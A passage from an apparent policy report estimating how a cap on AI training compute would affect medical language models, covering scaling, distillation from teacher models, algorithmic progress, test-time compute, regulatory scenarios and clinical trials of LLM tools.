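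Comet-L also had a lower AUROC than the specialised models on five of six tests of predicting who would develop a new disease within two years. This may be partly because Comet estimates risk from 60 simulations, so the lowest risk above zero it can produce is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each disease. On a measure better suited to rare events, Comet-L beat the specialised models on all six tests.

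These results come from past records, and nobody in the study used Comet to treat patients. The study shows that a small model can make useful predictions, but the team didn't compare Comet with a frontier language model, so it's unclear whether a larger general model would do worse. The records may be missing care that patients received elsewhere, and the team didn't check whether accuracy differed between groups of patients.

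#### Records run out before compute does

Comet's predictions improved steadily as the models got larger, and on most tasks they were still improving at 1 billion parameters. In an earlier study, *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained similar models on about 268 million tokens from a single Boston hospital. Predictions stopped improving once the models passed 28 million parameters, because there was too little data for anything larger. Comet was trained on about 500 times as many tokens.

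Waxler and colleagues worked out how to divide a given amount of compute, C, between the size of the model and the amount of training:

best number of parameters ∝ C^0.520
best number of training tokens ∝ C^0.512

A training run at the full 10^24 FLOP would have about 71 times as much compute as Comet-L. By these formulas, the model should have about 9 billion parameters and train on about 15 trillion tokens. Comet's training set has only about 136 billion tokens, so the model would have to go through the same records more than 100 times, compared with about 12 times for Comet-L. Epic's full database covers more than 300 million patients but has only about twice as many medical visits as the team used. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore hardly restrict models of this kind, because developers would run short of new patient records first.

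## Could these models have been built under a cap, and would later ones be better?

Developers built all the models compared so far without a cap. Several of these models learned partly from larger ones that a cap might have banned, so their scores may overstate how well medical models could have performed under one. But developers get better performance from the same compute each year, so the scores probably understate how well later models could perform. Which effect matters more depends on whether a cap would let hospitals keep using existing large models and let research on better algorithms continue.

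### Which models learned from larger ones?

Other models helped to train most of the main medical models. Some wrote questions and answers, and others graded replies or taught the graders.

| Medical model | Help from other models in medical training | Helper's training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | none disclosed | – |
| OpenBioLLM | closed models supplied pairs of better and worse answers | undisclosed |
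| MedGemma | a large teacher supplied answers, word probabilities and about 200,000 questions | undisclosed |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | an improved large teacher, plus teachers for CT, MRI and tissue images | undisclosed |
| Baichuan-M2 | DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the reasoning; unnamed models drafted and applied rubrics | 4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Baichuan-M3 | the program that splits replies into claims learned from GPT-5; an unnamed model graded replies | undisclosed |
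| AntAngelMed | undisclosed | – |

Some of these helper models probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it. By MIRI's count, GPT-4 had already passed that threshold in 2023, so a closed teacher model from 2024 or later may well have passed it too.

MedGemma depends on its teacher the most. For each answer, Google recorded the probabilities that the teacher gave to alternative words, which carry more information than the answer alone. Google also showed the teacher five existing questions at a time and asked it to write a new one, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report*. The text-only MedGemma 27B's only other medical training was reinforcement learning on exam questions. Its base model, Gemma 3, had also learned from a larger model throughout pretraining.

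MedGemma's skill with images depended less on a teacher model. Most of the image data came with doctors' reports or labels, and Google used reinforcement learning for all the later image training because it generalised better than copying example answers. For the next version, Google added teachers it had trained on its own scans and tissue slides, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, which doesn't give their size. Since their specialist skill came from the images, smaller teachers might have done nearly as well.

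Baichuan-M2's reliance on DeepSeek-R1 doesn't change whether it could have been built under either cap, because both models used between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which is within the higher cap but over the lower one. Baichuan-M2's graders probably didn't need a frontier model either. According to *Baichuan-M2*, the team built the rubric writer from a base model of the same design as Baichuan-M2 because larger models, though they wrote better rubrics, cost too much to run. GPT-5 had a narrow role in *Baichuan-M3*, splitting replies into claims. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to do this well enough to replace it, and people or a smaller model could presumably have written the training examples.

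Small medical models were still learning from stronger ones in 2026. *Gaokerena* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Persian-language model that learned from a DeepSeek reasoning model, and *VITAL* (2026) used a proprietary model to write explanations of medical images. Both teachers were given extra help. The DeepSeek model received the correct answer before explaining it, and the proprietary model received images with the relevant part highlighted. A teacher that already has the answer needs less skill, so a model built under a cap might be able to do the same job.

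### Training without a teacher

*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of whether medical models need a teacher. It describes AlphaMed, a pair of models trained with no other model to supply or judge their reasoning. They started from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They were then trained on 19,178 multiple-choice questions from the MedQA and MedMCQA training sets. Each model wrote eight answers per question. An answer earned one point if its final choice was correct and nothing otherwise, and training made the correct answers more likely.

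Liu and colleagues compared AlphaMed with HuatuoGPT-o1, which other researchers had made from the same Llama models using reasoning written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Stronger model's help in medical training | MedQA (%) | MedXpertQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 58.7 | 13.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | yes | 72.6 | 16.8 |
| AlphaMed 8B | no | 76.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 78.4 | 21.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | yes | 83.3 | 26.4 |
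| AlphaMed 70B | no | 87.5 | 32.6 |

AlphaMed beat the models that had a teacher at both sizes. It trained on MedQA questions, which partly explains its MedQA scores, but none of its training questions came from MedXpertQA. The larger AlphaMed gained 11 points on MedXpertQA, about as much as MedGemma 27B gained over its base model with a teacher's help. AlphaMed and HuatuoGPT-o1 also trained on different questions with different rewards, so comparing them doesn't isolate the teacher's effect. Still, the results make it hard to argue that medical exam scores depend on a large teacher.

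Both AlphaMed models would probably fit under a cap. If Meta trained their base models on as much text as other Llama 3 models, the smaller one took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and the larger one about 6 × 10^24. The medical stage would have added less than 2 × 10^20 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model, even if each of its roughly 154,000 answers was 2,000 tokens long. A developer could therefore have reached 76% on MedQA under the lower cap in 2025, and almost 88% under the higher one, without using a teacher model in the medical stage.

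The experiment leaves two kinds of dependence untested. Larger models may have helped Meta teach Llama 3.1 to follow instructions, although Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that they know of no distillation in the smaller Llama 3.1 models. AlphaMed also answers only multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues matched HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on several exams by training on just 2,400 easy questions, and they warn that high scores on these exams may not reflect real reasoning.

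For step-by-step diagnosis, a teacher model seems to matter more, since Hsu and colleagues' small model improved only when it learned from stronger models' attempts. But one of those stronger models was Baichuan-M3, which a 10^25 cap would allow. Nobody has run a comparable experiment for conversation. Removing the model that grades replies there would mean paying physicians to grade them or using a smaller model.

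### How much more does the same compute buy each year?

Better model designs, training methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. For example, GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but does better on many tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, and they measure it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability.

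*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the older estimate of about threefold a year, with a plausible range of roughly two- to sixfold. At threefold a year, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the available compute every seven or eight months. In other areas of computing, they have often taken one to two years to have that effect.

Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate in December 2025. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

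capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Llama, since Meta had trained each generation with a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

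e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 per year.

The estimate is very uncertain because it comes from so few model families. The first two generations of Llama give fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues distrust. The full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. If they look only at the models with the best algorithms for their compute, the central estimate rises to ninefold. They left out distilled models, so the figure doesn't depend on copying from larger models, which makes it more useful here.

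#### How long would 10^24 FLOP take to match 10^25?

On this scale, a model trained with a tenth of the compute scores 0.168 × ln(10) = 0.39 lower. That is the difference between GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, at its high setting. Better algorithms add 0.297 a year, so closing the gap takes 0.39 / 0.297 = 1.3 years. For any annual gain g, the formula is

years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(g).

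| Annual gain | Years for 10^24 to match a 10^25 model | Years for 10^24 to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Ninefold | 1.0 | 2.1 |

By the time the capped developer catches up with a model from the start of the period, other developers would have moved further ahead if they had no cap. Ho and colleagues found that better algorithms and more compute together raised frontier capability by 0.55 a year. At that rate, a developer with equally good algorithms would be about eight months behind the frontier with a tenth of the compute, and about 17 months behind with a hundredth. This roughly fits Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, though some of those small models were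 trained with help from larger ones.

#### Why the rate could change under a cap

Progress might be slower for developers who can't train large models, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and 75% at 10^25 FLOP. Ho and colleagues assumed equal gains at every scale because they lacked the data to check. Researchers also need compute to test ideas. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

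There is also evidence that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI base models predict text taken from the company's own code. The models' error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Some of the improvement may come from larger training runs, so these figures can't be converted directly into an annual efficiency gain. But they suggest that estimates based on models from 2025 and earlier are out of date.

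The price of using a model to reach a given test score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year (0.53^4 ≈ 0.08), according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). This much-quoted figure doesn't measure the compute needed to train a model, and it also reflects cheaper chips and smaller models, so it doesn't belong in the table above. The price does affect how much thinking a hospital can afford to buy from a model it already has.

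### Do medical models show the same progress?

If the same compute buys more each year, newer medical models should beat older ones trained with similar compute, and they do.

| Training FLOP | Older model | MedQA (%) | Newer model | MedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^23 | Meditron-7B (2023) | 52.0 | MedGemma 1.5 4B (2026) | 69.1 |
| About 8.5 × 10^23 | Meditron-70B (2023) | 70.2 | Qwen3 VL 4B (general, 2025) | 76.8 |
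| About 5 to 6 × 10^24 | OpenBioLLM-70B (2024) | 78.2 | Baichuan-M3 (2026) | 93.6 |

The smaller gain in the middle row is probably due to the choice of model. L1-30B-A5B, a medical model that may also fit under 10^24 FLOP, scored 87.5% in NAVER's tests. Using it instead would make the gain 17 points.

Pairs with similar scores but different compute give a rough annual rate:

- MedGemma 1.5 4B scored a point below Meditron-70B with about an eighth of the compute, a little over two years later. That suggests slightly less than threefold a year.
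- Qwen3 VL 4B came within a point and a half of OpenBioLLM-70B with about a seventh of the compute, around 18 months later. That suggests a little under fourfold.
- Baichuan-M2 scored a point above Llama 3.1 405B with about a eleventh of the compute, just over a year later. That suggests eight- or ninefold, but Baichuan-M2 reasons before it answers and Llama doesn't, so some of the gain is test-time compute.

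These rates fit the general estimates, but they are based on very few models and on scores from different testers. They also include help from teacher models, which isn't algorithmic progress. Scores can rise substantially even without a better base model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 55.3% on MedQA and AlphaMed 8B scored 76.2%. Their base models came from the same family and used about the same compute, so nearly all of that 21-point gain must have come from better medical training.

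Progress on MedXpertQA, the harder specialist exam, has been slower in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues measured OpenBioLLM-8B at 14.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. AntAngelMed, with almost the same training compute, later scored 25.4% in *Sage-Med*'s tests. That was higher than the 21.3% scored by OpenBioLLM-70B, which had used more than eight times as much compute. But at roughly six points a year, models of this kind would need most of a decade to reach Gemini 3 Pro's 78.2%.

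A straight-line projection of scores is probably too low. Ho and colleagues model test scores as an S-shaped curve, in which scores rise slowly while a test is too hard, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Google's leading model gained 35 points on MedXpertQA in one generation. Models under 10^24 FLOP may still be on the slow early part of the curve, but nobody can be sure when faster gains would begin.

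### What can test-time compute recover?

A cap on training leaves developers free to spend more compute on each answer. The amounts are small by comparison. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a 5,000-token answer from AntAngelMed takes

2 × (6.1 × 10^9) × 5,000 = 6.1 × 10^13 FLOP.

The compute allowed for one training run under a 10^24 cap is enough to generate about 16 billion such answers. A hospital could have the model attempt a difficult case 100 times using 6 × 10^15 FLOP, which would take one H100 about six seconds at its theoretical maximum speed. In practice it would take considerably longer, because chips generate text well below that speed. The cost in money is also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a 75% score on a difficult science exam, which cost about 30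 cents a question with o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The rate depends on the task, though, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

Taking the majority answer from repeated attempts helps when a model usually gets a question right. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, and all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time. If the chance is only 30%, because the model has learned something false, voting lowers it to 16%.

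Real language models repeat their mistakes, so they gain less from voting than this simple calculation predicts. Meditron-70B scored 65.4% on MedQA with one attempt. If each attempt independently had a 65.4% chance of being right on every question, a vote of five would have scored at least 77%. It scored 70.2%, even though the model also reasoned before each vote.

Longer reasoning works much better when a model has been trained for it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, asking Qwen2.5-32B to reason step by step barely changed its scores, which went from 75.3% to 74.9% on MedQA and from 13.9% to 14.6% on MedXpertQA. m1-32B, a medical model of the same size that was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used extra compute on each answer, scored 83.5% and 25.5%. AlphaMed's medical training stage was tiny, so a strict cap would still leave room for this kind of training.

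Reasoning helps less when a model lacks the knowledge it needs. Reinforcement learning on questions with definite answers made Baichuan-M2 clearly better at diagnosing complex cases and planning treatment, but helped less on questions that mostly test knowledge. The two gpt-oss models fit this pattern, since the smaller one at its highest reasoning setting still trailed the larger one at its lowest. Test-time compute can therefore make up for some lost training compute in diagnosis, but access to a medical library works better for rare facts.

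Extra reasoning also helps frontier models, so it won't necessarily narrow the gap between them and smaller models if hospitals can still use both. It is most valuable where a cap has made the larger models unavailable.

### Four versions of the rules

How much a cap would harm medicine depends on whether governments let people keep using existing models above the cap and whether they restrict research on algorithms. Both choices are largely separate from where the cap is set.

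| Existing models above the cap | Algorithm research | Today's performance | Future gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Free | Kept | Slower |
| Kept | Restricted, as MIRI proposes | Kept | Mostly lost |
| Withdrawn | Free | Lost at first, perhaps regained within a few years | Delayed |
| Withdrawn | Restricted | Lost while the rules last | Mostly lost |

If existing models stayed in use and algorithm research remained unrestricted, patients would lose nothing they have now. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 a year at fixed compute, a little over half the frontier's recent pace. Capped models would first have to catch up with existing ones before they could offer medicine something new. A developer using 10^24 FLOP would need about two and a half years to match a model trained with 10^26 if algorithms improved sixfold a year, or about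 four years if they improved threefold.

Governments would probably lower such a cap over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that as algorithms and chips improve, inspectors have to monitor ever smaller amounts of hardware to detect equally dangerous models. It estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold, so the cost of reaching a given capability falls almost fourfold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 10^24 cap would have to fall to about 10^23, roughly the compute used for MedGemma 4B, within two years to hold capability steady.

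Under MIRI's proposal, which restricts research, hospitals would keep today's best models and any others released before the agreement took effect, but lose most of the improvement that larger training runs and new algorithms would have brought. PauseAI's rule could have a similar effect without restricting research, because it also covers any general system that its developers expect to surpass GPT-4, however little compute it uses.

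Medical models would still improve somewhat under a cap. Developers could collect more medical data, build better tools and, within the limit on later training, adapt existing models with methods known before the agreement. They could also still use the outputs of large models to train small ones. Hospitals could keep models up to date on new drugs and guidelines by giving them access to a medical library and doing a modest amount of further training. Only the owners could retrain closed models, so medicine would depend on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to maintain theirs.

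Under a cap, the supply of open base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants, would matter more than it does now. The Baichuan-M2 team compared a Qwen2.5 base model with the newer Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant. The older model trained more stably and avoided a loss of performance. If companies released only assistants before the agreement began, medical developers might be stuck with less suitable starting points for years.

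**Existing models are withdrawn, but research stays free.** Miotti's treaty would start with this situation because it bans possessing and using models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Hospitals would have to switch to capped models at once, losing little accuracy on ordinary exam questions and much more on specialist ones. Large teacher models would also become unavailable, but small models already trained with their help would stay legal unless the rules counted the teacher's compute.

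If research continued at the estimated pace, capped models would take roughly one to two years to regain today's level for each tenfold reduction in compute. Losing large teacher models and large-scale experiments could slow the recovery. Patients who needed the better model in the meantime would not benefit from the recovery.

**If existing models were withdrawn and research were restricted**, medicine would lose the performance of today's largest models and the usual means of regaining it. Miotti's treaty could have the same result even without limits on research, because Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as algorithms improved. If they fell as fast as efficiency rose, the lower cap would cancel each gain. Developers would be left with better medical data, search tools and more compute per answer, which help least with the rare facts that small models have trouble storing.

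## Do differences in test scores reach patients?

Differences in test scores only partly reach patients, because people decide what to tell a model and whether to follow its advice. In a large experiment with the public, people using a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP did about as well as people using GPT-4o, and neither group did better than people without a model. Doctors seem to use more of a model's correct advice than the public does, but also to follow some of its mistakes. No trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians or patients to a small or a frontier model and compared the patients' health, so any estimate of how a cap on training compute would affect health rests on indirect evidence.

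### When the public uses the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 adults in the UK, who were each given up to two of ten written scenarios, including one that described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. Participants chose a response on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering.

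The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Llama 3 is the most relevant model to a compute cap because both its 8 and 70 billion parameter versions took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training compute, which is probably higher.

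| Result (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model alone chooses the right response | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

The people using these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

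GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 in choosing the right response almost disappeared when people used the models. The published test statistics imply that each group of users scored within about two points of the control group, and that the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups were at most about three points apart. With 600 answers in each group, the margin of error on that difference is nearly six points, so the study is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the better model.

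The conversations help explain the result. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 39% were correct, so users were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described the brain bleed in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

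Neither exams nor simulated patients predicted these problems. In some cases, scores above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions corresponded to user results below 20%. When GPT-4o played the user, it chose the right response 57% of the time, compared with 43% for real people. How often it named conditions correctly in each scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. Google's, Baichuan's and Hsu and colleagues' tests of diagnosis also used simulated patients, so those scores may overstate how well the models would do with real patients.

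Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, since developers such as Baichuan now train them to. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

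### Trials in clinics

Most trials with real patients have measured the quality of care or the patient's experience, not health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports an exception, a trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues conducted in 2025 at 16 Penda Health clinics in Kenya. They randomly gave about half of 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, a tool called AI Consult. It used GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during each visit and warn them of possible mistakes.

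The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The true effect is probably between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

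The tool did improve the officers' work. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis, and of an appropriate treatment plan, were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda clinics, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway, so there were few failures for better decisions to prevent.

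Officers often ignored good advice. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 serious warnings as safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of them. In 71.6% of cases, the experts considered the officers' choice to follow or ignore the advice unjustified. Persuading officers to act on the warnings would probably have helped more than making the warnings slightly more accurate. OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the earlier study, calls this kind of problem the "model-implementation gap".

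A capped model could probably provide whatever benefit AI Consult did. AI Consult used GPT-4o, and several models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP score far above GPT-4o on HealthBench.

Two Chinese trials used GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model whose size and training compute OpenAI hasn't disclosed. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients at two hospitals. The chatbot took a patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultation length, one of the main outcomes, averaged 3.1 minutes with the chatbot and 4.4 without it. Patients who used the chatbot rated communication at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4 among those who didn't, though patients knew whether they had used it.

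The other trial, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested a different chatbot with 2,113 people in 11 provinces. Half of them first watched short videos on how to use it. The main outcome was how well people understood their own health needs, which evaluators judged from the conversations. The average score was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without them. Both groups used the same model, so the improvement came from teaching people to use it.

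#### A trial with models that fit under a cap

The trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot from Dartmouth College, is the clearest example of a patient study using models that would be legal under a 10^25 FLOP cap. It recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, according to CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Therabot's developer, Nicholas Jacobson, told Crisis Now that the trial version ran on two open models, Falcon and Llama 2. The largest Llama 2 model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, and the largest Falcon model took less than 10^25.

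The main outcome was the change in symptoms. Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety by 31% and their concerns about eating by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Some people recover without treatment, so these figures overstate the chatbot's effect. The trial didn't test whether a larger model would have helped more. The researchers warn that such chatbots can be dangerous in a mental health crisis without a clinician's oversight. A larger model might handle those rare conversations better.

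### Running a small model inside the hospital

Small models have practical advantages that test scores don't measure. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a small model trained to extract details from radiology reports matched a leading hosted model while running on a single consumer graphics chip. A hospital that runs such a model itself keeps patient records in-house and pays no fee per question. It also decides when the model changes, whereas the owner of a hosted model can alter or withdraw it at any time.

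*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B could help pharmacists check prescriptions at a hospital in Shanghai. The model ran on the hospital's own network and received the official leaflet for each drug. Training it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, if Alibaba used as much text as for its other Qwen3 models. The main outcome was the accuracy of two junior pharmacists in judging 213 past prescriptions, which rose from 82.6% to 97.2% with the model's help. They missed one of the 62 faulty prescriptions with the model and 28 without it. The average review took about half as long with the model.

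The model made false statements about 19.7% of the prescriptions without the leaflets and 4.7% with them. None of the prescriptions contained a clinically significant drug interaction, one of the more dangerous errors, so the study doesn't show whether the model would catch one.

Small models did much worse on harder tasks at Lausanne University Hospital. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on French patient records. Llama 3.1 8B was almost perfect at finding an invented sentence hidden in a discharge letter. But none of the models summarised letters well, and clinicians were mostly dissatisfied with or neutral about their advice on decisions. The medical model Meditron3-Phi4 invented content in 55% of its translations. The team used older models without fine-tuning or a search tool and did not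 test a frontier model, so the results don't show how much a larger model would help.

Hospitals like the one in Lausanne have less to lose from a cap on training compute. Lausanne's rules prevent it from sending patient data to outside companies, and the available hardware limited the team to small models. A 10^25 FLOP cap would still allow such models, although future versions might improve more slowly without large models to help train them.

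A model that runs locally also works without an internet connection. In the rural pilot by Li and colleagues, people in mountainous regions completed only four of ten consultations. The team raised completion to 98% in later tests by adding offline functions and sending less data. Poor connections are therefore a weaker reason than patient privacy to run a model locally.

Doctors already use models that would fit under the higher cap. In a survey of general practitioners in China's Zhejiang province, 64.3% said they used DeepSeek, according to *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China*. There are few good studies of this use. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a review, found 176 articles on using DeepSeek for clinical decisions. Only nine of them followed cases forward in time, and only two were randomised trials.

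### A small and a frontier model at the same task

The closest comparison of a small and a frontier model in one clinical workflow used no real patients. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4.1, a frontier model of early 2025, write medical notes from 250 invented doctor-patient conversations. The team fine-tuned Gemma for the task and ran it on a single consumer computer. Automatic checkers compared each note with the conversation and returned faulty notes to the model, which had up to three attempts.

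| Result | Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Key facts included | 95.2% | 98.5% |
| Notes accepted at the first attempt | 26.8% | 74.8% |
| Notes accepted within three attempts | 75.2% | 98.4% |
| Critical invented claims, total | 13 | 1 |

The models differed by less than one point in factual accuracy, but the small one made 13 times as many critical errors. Average scores can therefore obscure most of the difference that matters to a patient. The checkers rejected every note in which they found a critical error. When the team passed Gemma's 62 rejected notes to GPT-4.1, the combined system produced an acceptable note for 249 of the 250 conversations. GPT-4.1's provider had also blocked two conversations about trauma and self-harm, which Gemma handled.

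This arrangement still depended on a powerful model, because the checkers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a cap made such models unavailable, a smaller model would have to check the notes and might miss more errors. The study also doesn't show how many errors the checkers missed. They reported ten critical errors in the reference notes supplied with the conversations, so either those notes were poor or the checkers were too strict.

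### How much do doctors correct a model's mistakes?

Doctors catch some of a model's errors, but not reliably. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing a model's answer and its sources. The model was Llama 4 Scout connected to a medical library, and it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

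Sources made the physicians more likely to accept both good and bad advice. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much a model's accuracy is worth to a doctor. Physicians were right on their own about 71% of the time, and a wrong answer from the model made them abandon a right one in about 35% of cases. They were wrong 29% of the time, and a right answer from the model corrected them in about 64% of cases. Replacing a wrong answer from the model with a right one therefore raises the chance that the physician is right by about

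0.71 × 0.35 + 0.29 × 0.64 = 0.43.

By this estimate, ten extra points of model accuracy raise doctors' accuracy by about four points. The estimate assumes that the model and the doctors make mistakes independently, and that doctors would trust a weaker model as much as a stronger one. It is also imprecise, because the model was wrong in only 48 of the cases where the physician had been right.

Chanda and colleagues also measured how much the gap between models narrows when they can search a medical library. On case reports published after the models' training, Gemma 3 improved from 37.5% to 60.2% and GPT-5 from 77.1% to 80.5%. This cut the gap from 40 points to 20, which would still make a difference of about nine points to a doctor's score. These figures cover only the 44% of questions where the search found enough evidence, so the library would help less across all questions.

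A higher average score doesn't always mean safer advice. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.1, scored 0.325. But Claude more often recommended treatments that the patient's condition ruled out. A hospital that cares most about avoiding harm might reasonably choose GLM-5.1.

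### Would a trial detect rare errors?

The field studies support the view that training, workflow and trust matter more than a few points of accuracy, at least for common problems. They provide much less evidence about hard cases. Bean and colleagues used common conditions, and the Penda trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral on arrival. About 60% of the patients it included had a fever or infection.

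Rare cases come up in ordinary clinics. A Kenyan clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her recognise an infant's possible heart defect, which she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect. The tool ran on GPT-4o, so the case supports giving clinics a model, but not necessarily a frontier one.

A serious loss could go unnoticed in a trial. Suppose that one patient in 100 has a rare disease, that the frontier model correctly diagnoses 16 percentage points more of these patients than the weaker model, which was GPT-5.4's lead over Baichuan-M3, and that doctors pass on 43% of that advantage. Among the 4,700 patients in one arm of the Penda trial, the weaker model would lead to about three more missed diagnoses, too few to detect among roughly 100 treatment failures. In a health system with 10 million patients, it would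 lead to about 7,000 more missed diagnoses.

Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Even for treatment failure, which is more common, a trial would need about 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. It would need more if it assigned the model to clinicians rather than to individual patients. Comparing two good models would probably require a trial at least that large, unless researchers recruited only patients with difficult or rare conditions.
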